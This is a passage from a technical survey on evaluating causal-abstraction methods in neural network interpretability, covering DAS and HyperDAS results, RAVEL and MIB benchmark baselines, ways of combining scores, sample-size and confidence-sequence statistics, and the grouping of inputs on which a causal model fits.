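A low Isolate score may also mean that the causal model is wrong. The model treats country and language as separate variables, but the network might retrieve the country first and work out the language from it in later layers. Even a perfect swap of the country would then change the language. If this were the whole explanation, swapping the language should not change the country. With ordinary DAS, swapping either attribute affected the other, which better fits the two attributes sharing directions in the network's activations. However, DAS was not trained to avoid picking up the other attribute in either case.

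Some isolation failures come from the labels. Most time zones in the dataset begin with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Paris". If we change the continent to Asia and the model then begins its time zone answer with "Asia", the test counts this as a failure, even though it is a reasonable consequence of the edit.

Better evidence comes from a more flexible method on a newer model. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each swap, given a description such as "the country of a city". They compared it with multi-task DAS on Llama3-8B, using new prompts about familiar entities:

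| Method | Cities: Cause | Cities: Isolate | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8% | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS, free choice of tokens | 70.8% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| HyperDAS, same treatment of base and source | 76.9% | 90.9% | 76.9% |

On cities, both versions of HyperDAS improved Cause and Isolate together, so the trade-off in multi-task DAS was partly a limitation of that method. But HyperDAS still chose very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. This pattern appeared in two models and with quite different methods, which is fairly strong evidence that Llama models store the two attributes together.

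The overall scores are harder to interpret. The HyperDAS version that could choose any token usually read a city's attributes from the last token of the source's name and wrote them to the second-last token of the base's name. If a token stores the attribute, HyperDAS should read and write it at the same position. When Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS to treat base and source alike, it lost most of its overall advantage over multi-task DAS, mainly because its score on verbs dropped. Their 76.0% for multi-task DAS is also not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because they used fewer attributes. For example, they kept only the past tense and the singular form for verbs.

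Sun and colleagues also found that a method can pass the Isolate test without isolating an attribute. Their second network had access to the base prompt, so it could detect the requested attribute. It learned to make a swap only when that was the attribute under test. This can score well on both tests even if the subspace carries every attribute. To prevent this, the researchers hid the part of the prompt that names the requested attribute and everything after it. Ordinary and multi-task DAS do not have this problem because they make the same kind of swap for every prompt.

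### RAVEL as a test of sparse autoencoders

In the 2024 results, sparse autoencoders scored below 50%. For the language of new cities, their Isolate score was 92% and their Cause score 5%, so the swaps had little effect of any kind. This may have been partly because Huang and colleagues chose the features with a linear probe, which finds features that predict the attribute but need not affect the answer.

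Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) changed this step in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders that includes RAVEL as one of its eight tests. They trained a mask to choose features by the results of swaps, using 7,000 training pairs divided equally between Cause and Isolate, and measured both scores on another 3,000 pairs. Their version uses three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Of the two attribute pairs that had not separated, it keeps country and language but leaves out latitude and longitude.

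To estimate what is achievable, Karvonen and colleagues trained a multi-task DAS rotation and a mask together on the same task. This reached a Disentangle score of 0.87, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for multi-task DAS in 2024. The model, attributes and training all differed, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from Gemma-2-2B storing the attributes more separately.

The benchmark covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. On RAVEL, the best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. It may do better because it avoids a common fault of other autoencoders. Training pushes them to use as few active features as possible, so a feature for "Asia" may stay off whenever a feature for "India" is on. Swapping the "Asia" feature would then do little to change the continent the model gives for an Indian city.

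Autoencoders with more than 400 active features per token also did better on RAVEL than those in the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few features can be active, each has to combine several concepts. If so, the features easiest for people to inspect one by one may be worse at separating attributes.

An autoencoder can also lose points before it swaps any features, because it never reproduces the original vector exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the missing part back after the swap, but this often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out. A low Isolate score for an autoencoder may therefore reflect poor reconstruction as well as mixed features.

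Later designs have improved the Cause score in particular. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an autoencoder that scored 0.6, about twice as high as others with a similar number of active features.

Chosen features can score high on both tests even if other features also carry the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues note that when a concept is spread over many features, changing a few important ones can be enough to change the answer. They therefore added tests that set the chosen features to zero and check whether a probe can still recover the attribute. If it can, other features carry the attribute too.

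## How the mix of pairs and simple baselines shape the score

If a network answers every base input correctly, its score without any intervention equals the share of invariance and masked pairs in the test. This no-edit baseline can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how the researcher built the pairs. An IIA of 60% may therefore be far above the baseline or below it.

### A benchmark with fixed pairs

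The benchmark *MIB* has two tracks. One scores circuits, which are sets of network components that together perform a task. In the other, the causal-variable track, researchers receive a causal model for each task and try to find one of its variables in a language model. They submit a function that turns an activation vector into features, and they specify which features to swap and at which token positions.

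Every base prompt comes with fixed source prompts, so all methods face the same pairs:

| Task | Example | Variables | How sources differ from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position and identity of the repeated name | Position, identity or both |
| Multiple choice (object colours or school science) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four options | Position and letter of the correct option | Position, letters or both |
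| Two-digit addition | 17 + 25 | Carry from the ones digits | Random numbers, or numbers chosen to change the carry |
| RAVEL | "Paris is in the continent of" | Continent, country and language | A different city, in a question or a Wikipedia sentence |

At each layer, the benchmark takes the best score among a few token positions. It then reports the average of these scores over all layers, along with the best layer's score. For indirect object identification, it instead makes the swaps at fixed attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

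### What an untouched network scores

In indirect object identification, the network has to complete the sentence with the name that appears only once, which is Mary in the example. Muratore and Mathis measured the IIA of several edits for both variables:

| Edit | Position of the repeated name | Identity of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% |
| Random subspace | 40.5% | 99.4% |
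| Whole output of the chosen heads | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| DAS | 79.0% | 98.8% |

For identity, doing nothing gets the highest score. The reason is in the benchmark's causal model, which predicts how far the network prefers the correct name to the repeated one. It measures this preference as a difference in logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities:

D = 0.048 + 2.005 · P + 0.768 · T

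P is 1 if the position is still that of the base and −1 if the swap has inverted it. T is defined the same way for identity. Without a swap, D is 2.821. Inverting the position makes D −1.189, so the network should give the repeated name. Inverting the identity lowers D only to 1.285, so the network should still give the correct name. Swapping identity alone should never change the answer, so the test has no sensitivity pairs for that variable. For position, two of the three kinds of source invert it and one leaves it unchanged, which gives the 33.3%.

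The random subspace in the table has as many directions as the learned one but is untrained. In large vectors, swapping a few random directions usually changes very little, so the score is close to the score with no edit. In two-digit addition, for example, half the sources are random numbers, which change the carry about half the time, and the other half always change it. An unedited network should therefore pass about 25% of the pairs, and random subspaces score 26%. DAS averages 31% for the carry in Gemma-2-2B, which is almost no improvement, and 54% in Llama-3.1-8B.

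When the variable is the letter of the correct option, the benchmark allows DAS to use half of the vector's directions. A random subspace of that size scores 19% in Gemma-2-2B, although an untouched network would almost never pass. The random baseline therefore also accounts for how much of the vector a method may copy.

The baselines matter most on RAVEL, where half of the pairs ask about an attribute other than the swapped one. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

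| What the swap copies | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 48% (62%) | 49% (57%) | 45% (56%) |
| Random subspace | 61% (62%) | 50% (51%) | 55% (55%) |
| Autoencoder features chosen by a mask | 64% (72%) | 49% (56%) | 53% (59%) |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 66% (71%) | 53% (65%) | 54% (58%) |
| DAS subspace | 75% (85%) | 57% (67%) | 62% (70%) |

For continent, the whole-state swap scores 13 points lower than a random subspace. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that we should expect this swap to fail on RAVEL because it also changes the attributes that should stay the same. At its best layer, the swap scores 62%, the same as the random subspace, probably because it has little effect on the answer there.

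An autoencoder's language features score 53%, two points below the random subspace in the second row. Without that baseline, 53% would look like partial success. DAS beats the random subspace by modest margins of 14 points for continent and 7 each for country and language.

A baseline also changes how large an improvement looks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team added a non-linear function to the training of DAS and raised the average for continent in Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to 84%. A random subspace scores 62% in that model, so the margin over random grew from 13 points to 22. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods need more controls, because the added function might learn the variable itself.

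### Multiple-choice results by family

The multiple-choice pairs come in three families, as in the earlier banana example: the source differs from the base only in the position of the correct option, only in the letters, or in both. When we look for the part of the network that carries the position, the pairs where only the letters differ are invariance pairs, and the rest are sensitivity pairs.

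Muratore and Mathis break down the scores at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B in this way. The first two rows below are calculated from the causal model, and the others are measurements:

| Edit | Only position differs | Only letters differ | Both differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Makes the network give the source's answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| DAS | 100% | 89.5% | 85.6% | 91.7% |
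| Programmable Semantic Interventions | 100% | 91.4% | 79.3% | 90.2% |

The first row explains the measured no-edit score of 33.3%. The second row describes an edit that copies everything, including the letter, and it gets the same average for the opposite reason. (In practice it would score a little higher, because the two letters sometimes happen to coincide.)

Both methods get 100% when only the position differs, but a part that carries the letter would pass those pairs too. When both the position and the letters differ, DAS scores about six points higher, which is only two or three of the 37 pairs. On the 35 pairs where only the letters differ, the two methods are less than one pair apart.

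Actually swapping the whole state at layer 17 scored 75.3%, far above the second row. In 44 of the pairs where both differ, copying the position and copying the letter predict different answers. The network gave the answer predicted by copying the position in 45.5% of these pairs and the source's letter in 13.6%. The vector at layer 17 therefore seems to carry mainly the position, with the letter appearing in later layers.

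The letters have to vary for this test to work. When Muratore and Mathis relabelled all the options a to d, every learned subspace and the whole-state swap scored 100%. With fixed labels, the second option is always b, so copying the source's letter gives the same answer as copying its position. This may also explain why, on science questions, one subspace made the network give the source's answer in 94.8% of randomly paired natural questions but scored only 70.0% on the benchmark's pairs, where the letters vary.

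The addition task has a similar problem. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry. The source 21 + 60 = 81 has none, so copying the carry should change the answer to 81. But copying the tens digit of the source's answer also gives 81. A random source such as 42 + 29 = 71 distinguishes the two. It also has a carry, so copying the carry should leave the answer at 91, whereas copying the tens digit gives 71. In *MIB*, DAS appeared to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B when the sources were chosen to change only the carry, but failed completely with random sources. The average over both kinds of source was 54%, which could easily be misread as DAS having partly found the carry.

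### Four ways to combine two scores

Benchmarks need a single number to rank methods. Let S be the accuracy on sensitivity pairs and I the accuracy on invariance pairs. These are four ways to combine them:

- Mean: (S + I) / 2
- Minimum: the lower of S and I
- Harmonic mean: 2SI / (S + I), or 0 if both are 0
- Rescaled mean: (A − A₀) / (100% − A₀), where A is the mean and A₀ is the mean for a baseline

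The table applies them to the three-bit running example and to the position variable in the multiple-choice task, using no edit as the baseline for rescaling. For the multiple-choice task, S is the average of its two sensitivity families.

| Edit | S | I | Mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, on either task | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole-state swap, running example | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
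| Whole-state swap that transfers the source's answer, multiple choice | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | −50% |
| DAS, multiple choice | 92.8% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 82.3% |

The plain mean is the usual choice. Huang et al. and Karvonen et al. both use it for RAVEL. It is easy to understand, but an intervention that does nothing scores 50%.

The minimum gives 0% for doing nothing, and for any other complete failure on one class. However, it leaves out the higher score and tends to be too low when there are few pairs. If both true accuracies are 90% and we measure each on 35 pairs, the lower of the two measurements will average about 87%.

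Like the minimum, the harmonic mean is zero when either score is zero, and it otherwise lies between the minimum and the mean. Using it instead of the mean can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Huang and colleagues tested for the language of new cities, autoencoder features had a Cause score of 5.0% and an Isolate score of 91.8%, while principal components had 33.3% and 34.2%. The autoencoder scores higher on the mean, by 48.4% to 33.8%, but principal components score higher on the harmonic mean, by 33.7% to 9.5%. Neither method found the language. Swapping the autoencoder features had almost no effect, and swapping the principal components spoiled most of the answers that should have stayed the same. Rescaling the mean so that making no edit, which averages 50%, scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100% gives −3% for the autoencoder and −33% for principal components, which describes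 both results better.

Rescaling also makes tasks easier to compare. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS has similar average scores for continent on RAVEL (75%) and position on the multiple-choice task (77%), but a random subspace scores 61% on the first and 33% on the second. DAS therefore achieves 36% of the possible improvement over a random subspace for continent and 66% for position. The circuit track of *MIB* rescales its scores in much the same way, with 0 for a network whose components have all been disabled and 1 for the full network.

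Rescaling works badly when the baseline is high. If the baseline is 95%, each point of IIA becomes 20 rescaled points, so random variation between samples has a large effect on the rescaled score. For the identity of the repeated name, making no edit already scores 100%, so the formula divides by zero, which makes it obvious that the pairs cannot test the variable.

None of the four rules gives the whole-state swap a score of zero in the running example, because with only two possible outputs the swap is often right by chance, even on pairs where it copies the wrong value of r. Using the whole-state swap as the baseline instead would penalize locations that hold only the variable, where copying everything is correct and should get a perfect score. It is therefore better to publish S and I separately, with both baselines, and to use a combined score only for ranking.

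### What counts as the predicted output

*PLOT* defines IIA in terms of "task-dependent output agreement", which leaves researchers to decide what counts as a match. The strictest common rule requires the network's freely written answer to match exactly. A more lenient rule compares only the probabilities of the listed options. On indirect object identification without any edits, Llama-3.1-8B gets 71% under the first rule and 100% under the second, because it always gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name but often writes something that is neither.

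The difference is also large for answers of several tokens. Gemma-2-2B writes numbers one digit at a time, and the benchmark requires every digit to be right. At layer 19, the subspace that Muratore and Mathis trained for the carry scored 46.3% under this strict rule. It scored 71.3% under a lenient rule that checked only whether the network ranked the predicted sum above the sum with the opposite carry. The swap often transferred the carry, but the network wrote a number that matched neither sum. The lenient rule helps show whether the variable was transferred, although guessing would score 50%. The strict rule is a better test of whether the causal model predicts what the network will write.

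Checking only the first token takes less compute, but it can count a wrong answer as right when both answers begin with the same token, as "South Africa" and "South Korea" may. The benchmark therefore checks two tokens on RAVEL.

An exact match also misses changes that are too small to alter the answer. Yang and colleagues make this point about edited prompts, where the probability of "yes" can fall from 95% to 85% without affecting the share of changed answers. For this reason, the benchmark scores indirect object identification by the squared error between the logit difference that the causal model predicts and the one that the edited network produces. Lower is better:

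| Edit | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.19 | 5.39 |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 3.69 |
| Whole output of the chosen heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| DAS, published result | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DAS, rerun by Muratore and Mathis | 2.27 | 2.93 |

Squared error reveals an effect of identity that IIA could not detect, but it needs baselines just as much as IIA does. An error of 3 is poor for position, where even copying the whole output gives 2.45, but about average for identity. The rerun of DAS differs from the published result for identity by 0.85, about a quarter of the gap between the score with no edit and the best score, so small differences between methods on this variable mean little.

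Another option is to compare whole probability distributions. On the natural science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace to reproduce the network's probabilities for all four options and another to reproduce only its top answer. The edited network agreed with the source's answer in 94.8% of pairs with the first subspace and 92.9% with the second. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, was 0.020 for the first and 0.117 for the second. The second subspace transferred nearly as many answers but distorted the network's confidence much more. With no edit, the answers agreed in 25.6% of pairs, close to the 25% expected by chance for two random questions with four options.

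### Which examples and layers count

*MIB* discards every pair in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly. This filter keeps task failures out of the score and makes the no-edit baseline equal the share of pairs for which the causal model predicts no change. Without it, mistakes on the base would also lower the baseline.

However, the filter can change the mix of pairs. In the multiple-choice test, each family starts with 50 pairs. Gemma-2-2B answers all the sources correctly when only the position differs, but 70% when the letters are random and 74% when both differ. The filter therefore leaves 50, 35 and 37 pairs, and the two smaller families keep only the letters that the network handles well. If we pooled the remaining 122 pairs instead of averaging the families, the no-edit score would fall from 33.3% to 28.7%, although neither the network nor the causal model had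 changed.

Filtering matters less during training. When Muratore and Mathis trained on all prompts instead of only those answered correctly, their score fell by 0.9 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The choice of which answers count as correct can still affect which method scores higher. On the filtered science pairs, a subspace trained on correct answers scored 71.5%, compared with 70.0% for one trained on the network's own probabilities. On unfiltered pairs scored against the network's own answers, the subspace trained on probabilities did better, with 94.8% compared with 92.4%. This second comparison is more relevant for learning what the network computes, including its mistakes.

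The last choice is whether to report the best layer or the average across layers. The best layer shows whether a method can find the variable anywhere, but some layers make this too easy. At the last layer above the final token, a whole-state swap always transfers the answer letter, so its best score in Gemma-2-2B is 100%, while its average is 61%. For the position variable in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the whole-state swap and DAS score 99% and 100% at their best layers, but their averages are 49% and 78%.

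Averaging over layers avoids relying on a lucky result from one layer, but it lowers a method's score when some layers don't contain the variable. If a network computes a variable halfway through and uses it soon afterwards, even a perfect method will have a mediocre average. The average also depends on which token positions the researcher tries. In the multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis found that the token of the correct letter worked best in early layers and the final token worked best in late ones. Neither position carried the variable in every layer, but taking the better one at each layer kept the average high.

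Plotting every layer and the baselines on the same axes avoids most of these problems. When Muratore and Mathis plotted their RAVEL results this way, the curve for their method stayed close to the random subspace's at every depth. The layer average of 68% for continent in Gemma-2-2B does not show this.

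## How many pairs to sample, and where the failures lie

Some scores in the previous section come from very few pairs. In the multiple-choice test, only 35 pairs remained in the family where just the letters differ. If a network passes 31 of 35 randomly drawn pairs, its score is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from 73% to 97%. With a sample this small, a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

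### The average that IIA estimates

The true score is the average over all the pairs the researcher could have drawn, so it depends on how the researcher draws them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) specifies one distribution for the inputs and another for the swaps, including the sources and the variables to copy. A researcher who changes either distribution tests a different claim, however many pairs they run.

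Asiaee measured the effect of this choice on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Reduced copies of the network, which kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, served as the causal models. Each test replaced the values of a random selection of the kept units with their values from another image, in both the original network and a reduced copy. The test passed if the two networks then gave the same digit.

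| How the reduced network was made | IIA, each unit copied with probability 10% | IIA, each unit copied with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Dropping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At the lower rate, a swap copies about 26 of the 256 units, and at the higher rate about 128. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of small edits needs the first column, and one who wants the reduced network to hold up under large edits needs the second. Readers can't tell which claim a score of 99% supports unless the copying rate is reported with it.

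### How many pairs a given margin takes

Once the distributions are fixed, the number of pairs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. For a margin of error ε and a probability δ of being wrong, it is enough to test

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

pairs. For a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n = 3.689 / 0.0008, or about 4,600.

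| Margin at 95% confidence | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 2 points | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |

These numbers apply to each class of pair separately. If a researcher tests 4,612 pairs and 10% are sensitivity pairs, the overall IIA has a margin of 2 points, but the accuracy on the 461 sensitivity pairs has a margin of 6.3. A 2-point margin for each of the sensitivity, invariance and masked classes requires 4,612 pairs per class. For all three intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, δ must be divided by three, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 pairs per class.

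Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the swaps fail. When the score is close to 0% or 100%, the results vary less, so fewer pairs are enough. Each swap either passes or fails, so researchers can also use exact binomial intervals, as Asiaee notes. With these intervals, roughly 500 pairs give a margin of 2 points when the score is near 95%.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. The 2021 study of language inference ran a million swaps per location, but all of them came from the same 1,000 examples. If those examples were unusually easy, the million pairs were too. The sample is therefore much more informative about those 1,000 examples than about new ones.

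### Stopping when the score looks good

All of these intervals require the researcher to choose the number of pairs before seeing any results. But people often check the score after 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs and stop when it is high enough. The statistics paper *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls this a well-known form of "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

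At any one sample size, a 95% interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time. But the running score fluctuates as results come in, so checking the interval repeatedly raises the chance of seeing a miss. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and if the checks continue indefinitely, one eventually will. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that if one keeps computing ordinary intervals as the sample grows, eventually no value lies in all of them.

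A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every pair, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The researcher can therefore look at the interval at any time and stop sampling for any reason.

The simplest version divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. This makes the interval wider at each size, so a margin of 2 points takes about 31,000 pairs instead of 4,612.

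A better version uses betting. To test whether the true IIA could be 90%, suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each swap passing, at odds that would be fair if the IIA were exactly 90%. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each pass multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the IIA is 90%, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the researcher can rule out 90%. The interval consists of the IIA values that such bets have not ruled out.

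A run of 62 passes is enough to reach 20 dollars. A test with a fixed sample size would need 29 passes in a row to show that the IIA is above 90%, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of passes needed in this case.

### Results for MNIST and GPT-2

On MNIST, with a copying rate of 10%, the betting method needed 64 tests to show that the best reduced network had an IIA of at least 90%, while the simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141. For the network with merged units, showing an IIA of at least 95% took 342 tests with betting and 9,849 without. At a copying rate of 50%, none of the reduced networks reached an IIA of 90%.

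Asiaee also checked the guarantee by repeating an evaluation 500 times, looking at the interval after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the repetitions, and the simpler intervals contained it in all 500.

The GPT-2 experiment uses a related score. GPT-2 Small completed sentences from the indirect object identification task, and Asiaee copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a normal prompt into a run on an altered one. The score is the share of the model's original preference for the correct name that this copying restores. Sets of 3 to 13 heads restored between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 tests, the simpler method had a margin of about 7 points, far too wide to separate the sets. Betting reduced the margin to about half a point, which was narrow enough to show that three heads restore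 nearly as much as thirteen.

Confidence sequences account for checking one score repeatedly, but not for picking the best of many scores. One simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For the 520 rotations in the full DAS search on the multiple-choice task, a 2-point margin would then require about 12,400 pairs per rotation. Reporting the chosen rotation's score on held-out pairs takes much less computation.

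A researcher who has found some failures may also want to draw more swaps like them. The plain average would then be too low, because the sample would contain too many difficult swaps. Asiaee corrects for this by multiplying each result by the swap's probability under the stated distribution, divided by its probability under the one actually used. In a small comparison, however, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. Showing that an IIA was below 70% took a median of 118 tests rather than 88, and showing that another was above 90% took 3,800 rather than 1,217.

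### Rare errors

A causal model can have a high score with a narrow interval and still be wrong in a rare but systematic way. If a wrong model disagrees with the network on a fraction p of swaps, the chance that n random swaps all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. We therefore need about 3/p swaps for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. An error that affects 1% of swaps requires a sample of 299, and one that affects 0.1% requires 2,995.

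*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026) tested this relation on transformers whose algorithm was known. The researchers used Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. Their program ranks each token in a sequence by counting how many others are smaller. They compared the correct causal model with a wrong one that gives the first token the highest rank when it should have the lowest. The models differ only when the first token is the smallest, which happens in 1 out of ℓ sequences of length ℓ.

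For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time grew in proportion to the length, at about 2.5ℓ. The transformers also grew with the sequence length, but the rarity of the error was enough to predict the cost. (The measurement used metrics that the researchers had designed themselves, but the argument applies to IIA as well.)

A compiled transformer makes no mistakes, so a single failed swap is enough to reject a causal model. Trained networks are harder to test because they may fail some swaps for unrelated reasons. If a network already fails 5% of swaps this way, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 pairs, and an extra 1% of systematic failures would be easy to overlook.

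Choosing pairs deliberately helps more than adding random ones. Suppose an alignment fails on 10% of sensitivity pairs, and only 2% of random pairs are sensitivity pairs. Finding a failure with 95% probability then takes about 1,500 random pairs but only 29 sensitivity pairs.

### Grouping the inputs on which a causal model works

With enough pairs, a researcher can establish that an IIA is 78%, give or take a point, but not whether the failures are scattered or all involve one kind of input. Li and colleagues proposed a way to find out in May 2026, which they call bucketing:

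1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment with DAS or another method.
2. Run the swap on every pair of inputs in both directions. Draw a graph with the inputs as points, and join two inputs if both swaps pass.
3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. Set it aside and repeat the search on the rest.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

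In the 2021 study, a single failure could split a group. The 98% threshold prevents this. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links, repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the group most densely linked, and returns the largest group it finds.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task. The input has six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and three facts about them determine the answer:

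- A: t₂ and t₄ differ.
- B: t₀ and t₅ differ.
- C: t₁ and t₃ are equal.

The answer is true if A and B both hold, or if C holds. Each of the three facts is true half the time. GPT-2 Small learned the task with 99.7% accuracy, but it could have done so in more than one way. For example, it could compute "A or C" and "B or C", then answer true only if both hold.

The first causal model had only one variable, the answer. DAS found a direction in layer 7, several tokens before the end of the prompt, with an IIA of about 78%. Taken alone, this result suggests that the network has mostly computed the answer by that point.

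The graph split into two groups, one in which A and B were never both true and one in which they always were. In the first group, the answer is the same as C, so a direction that carries only C looks as if it carries the answer.

The measured IIA of 78% is close to what this explanation predicts. If the direction carries only C, a swap fails when C is false on the source and exactly one of the two inputs has both A and B true. This happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 18.75% of random pairs, which would give an IIA of 81.25%.

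The first group is better evidence than the second. In the first, the answer changes with C, so many of the pairs are sensitivity pairs. In the second, the answer is always "true", so an edit that did nothing would pass every pair.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable. Using DAS, they found a near-perfect match at a later token in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs for the weaker match, A was always false in one group, so they split the variable into A and B. They had now recovered the whole formula, starting from only the answer. The near-perfect score for "A and B" is the best evidence that the network uses this formula rather than the alternative, which has no such step.

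### Entity binding and factual recall

The second test used a prompt with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" One hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct identifies the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. Li and colleagues swapped whole vectors at the last token in layer 15 for all pairs among 512 prompts, and only 24% of the pairs were joined.

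The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Selecting these four positions with a simple rule gave a group with an IIA of 90% on new prompts, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features gave one with 98%. Because the group contains questions about several positions, many swaps within it should change the answer, so these scores are good evidence for the hypothesis on those inputs.

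Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found that this explanation works well at the ends of the list but poorly in the middle. They proposed two further mechanisms. In one, the network uses the word in the question ("cup") to find the right statement. In the other, it retrieves a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if the answer appears in the prompt. Bucketing found the same weak region without anyone checking each position by hand, but it doesn't show which of these mechanisms the network uses there.

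The third test concerned the RAVEL subspace that Li and colleagues had trained to change a city's language without changing its other attributes. On held-out pairs, its IIA for language was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs in the graph were joined. English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities each formed a clear group with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low IIA.

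The high scores within clusters do not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the subspace reduces the languages to a few coarse clusters. Swaps between two English-speaking cities are invariance pairs for language, so a subspace with no effect would produce the same groups. Researchers should therefore count the sensitivity pairs in each group before treating it as a region where the causal model works.

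### Combining causal models

If one causal model fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) builds a single model that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs.

Their main example is GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In the layers between, every partial sum had a middling score. The sum of the first two numbers scored highest, which is plausible for a model that reads from left to right. Still, no single partial sum described what these layers were doing.

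A causal model whose only variable is the total scored 100% at every layer. It is also useless, because it makes no claim about how the network gets there. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that nothing else explains. They then measure two things:

- Faithfulness is the IIA on the inputs assigned to a causal model.
- Strength is the share of inputs assigned to something other than the trivial model. It measures how much of the input space the explanation covers.

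The researcher sets a minimum faithfulness. For each candidate causal model, the method builds a graph like the one used in bucketing, except that a pair counts as half a link if the swap passes in only one direction. It then finds the largest group of inputs on which some candidate meets the minimum, assigns the group to that candidate, and repeats with the remaining inputs.

The gains were clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 Small evaluated short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the minimum faithfulness was 100%, single causal models covered at most about half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a minimum of 80%, every causal model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. On the addition task at layer 7, combining models also helped when the minimum was between 90% and 100%, and made no difference at 80%.

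An IIA of 80% therefore could not distinguish the candidates on either task, although they are quite different accounts of what the network computes. Requiring perfect agreement did distinguish them, but left some inputs unexplained.

The higher coverage comes with more freedom to fit the data. The method chooses the groups using the same swaps that determine their scores, and it tests swaps only between inputs in the same group. On a task with true-or-false answers, some inputs may also be grouped together because their answers rarely change. The method outputs a list of inputs for each causal model, but no rule for assigning new inputs. A list can cover every input when there are only 64 or 1,000, but for ordinary text, the combined model would need something like the classifier from bucketing to predict how the network handles a new prompt.

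## Learned edits that move the output more than the network does

Copying part of a network's state sometimes changes the output more than copying all of it. In one experiment with GPT-2 Small, copying the whole vector at one location lowered the network's preference for the correct name by 124%, reversing it. Copying only a single learned direction of that vector lowered the preference by 141%.

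A learned edit can harmlessly move the output more than a whole-state swap does when the base and source differ in several ways. In the XOR-first network, copying a and b can give the predicted output where a whole-state swap fails because it also copies r. But the two GPT-2 inputs differed only in the variable under test, so the whole-state swap copied no other difference that could interfere. The learned edit's extra effect must come either from the network or from the way researchers chose the direction.

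### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

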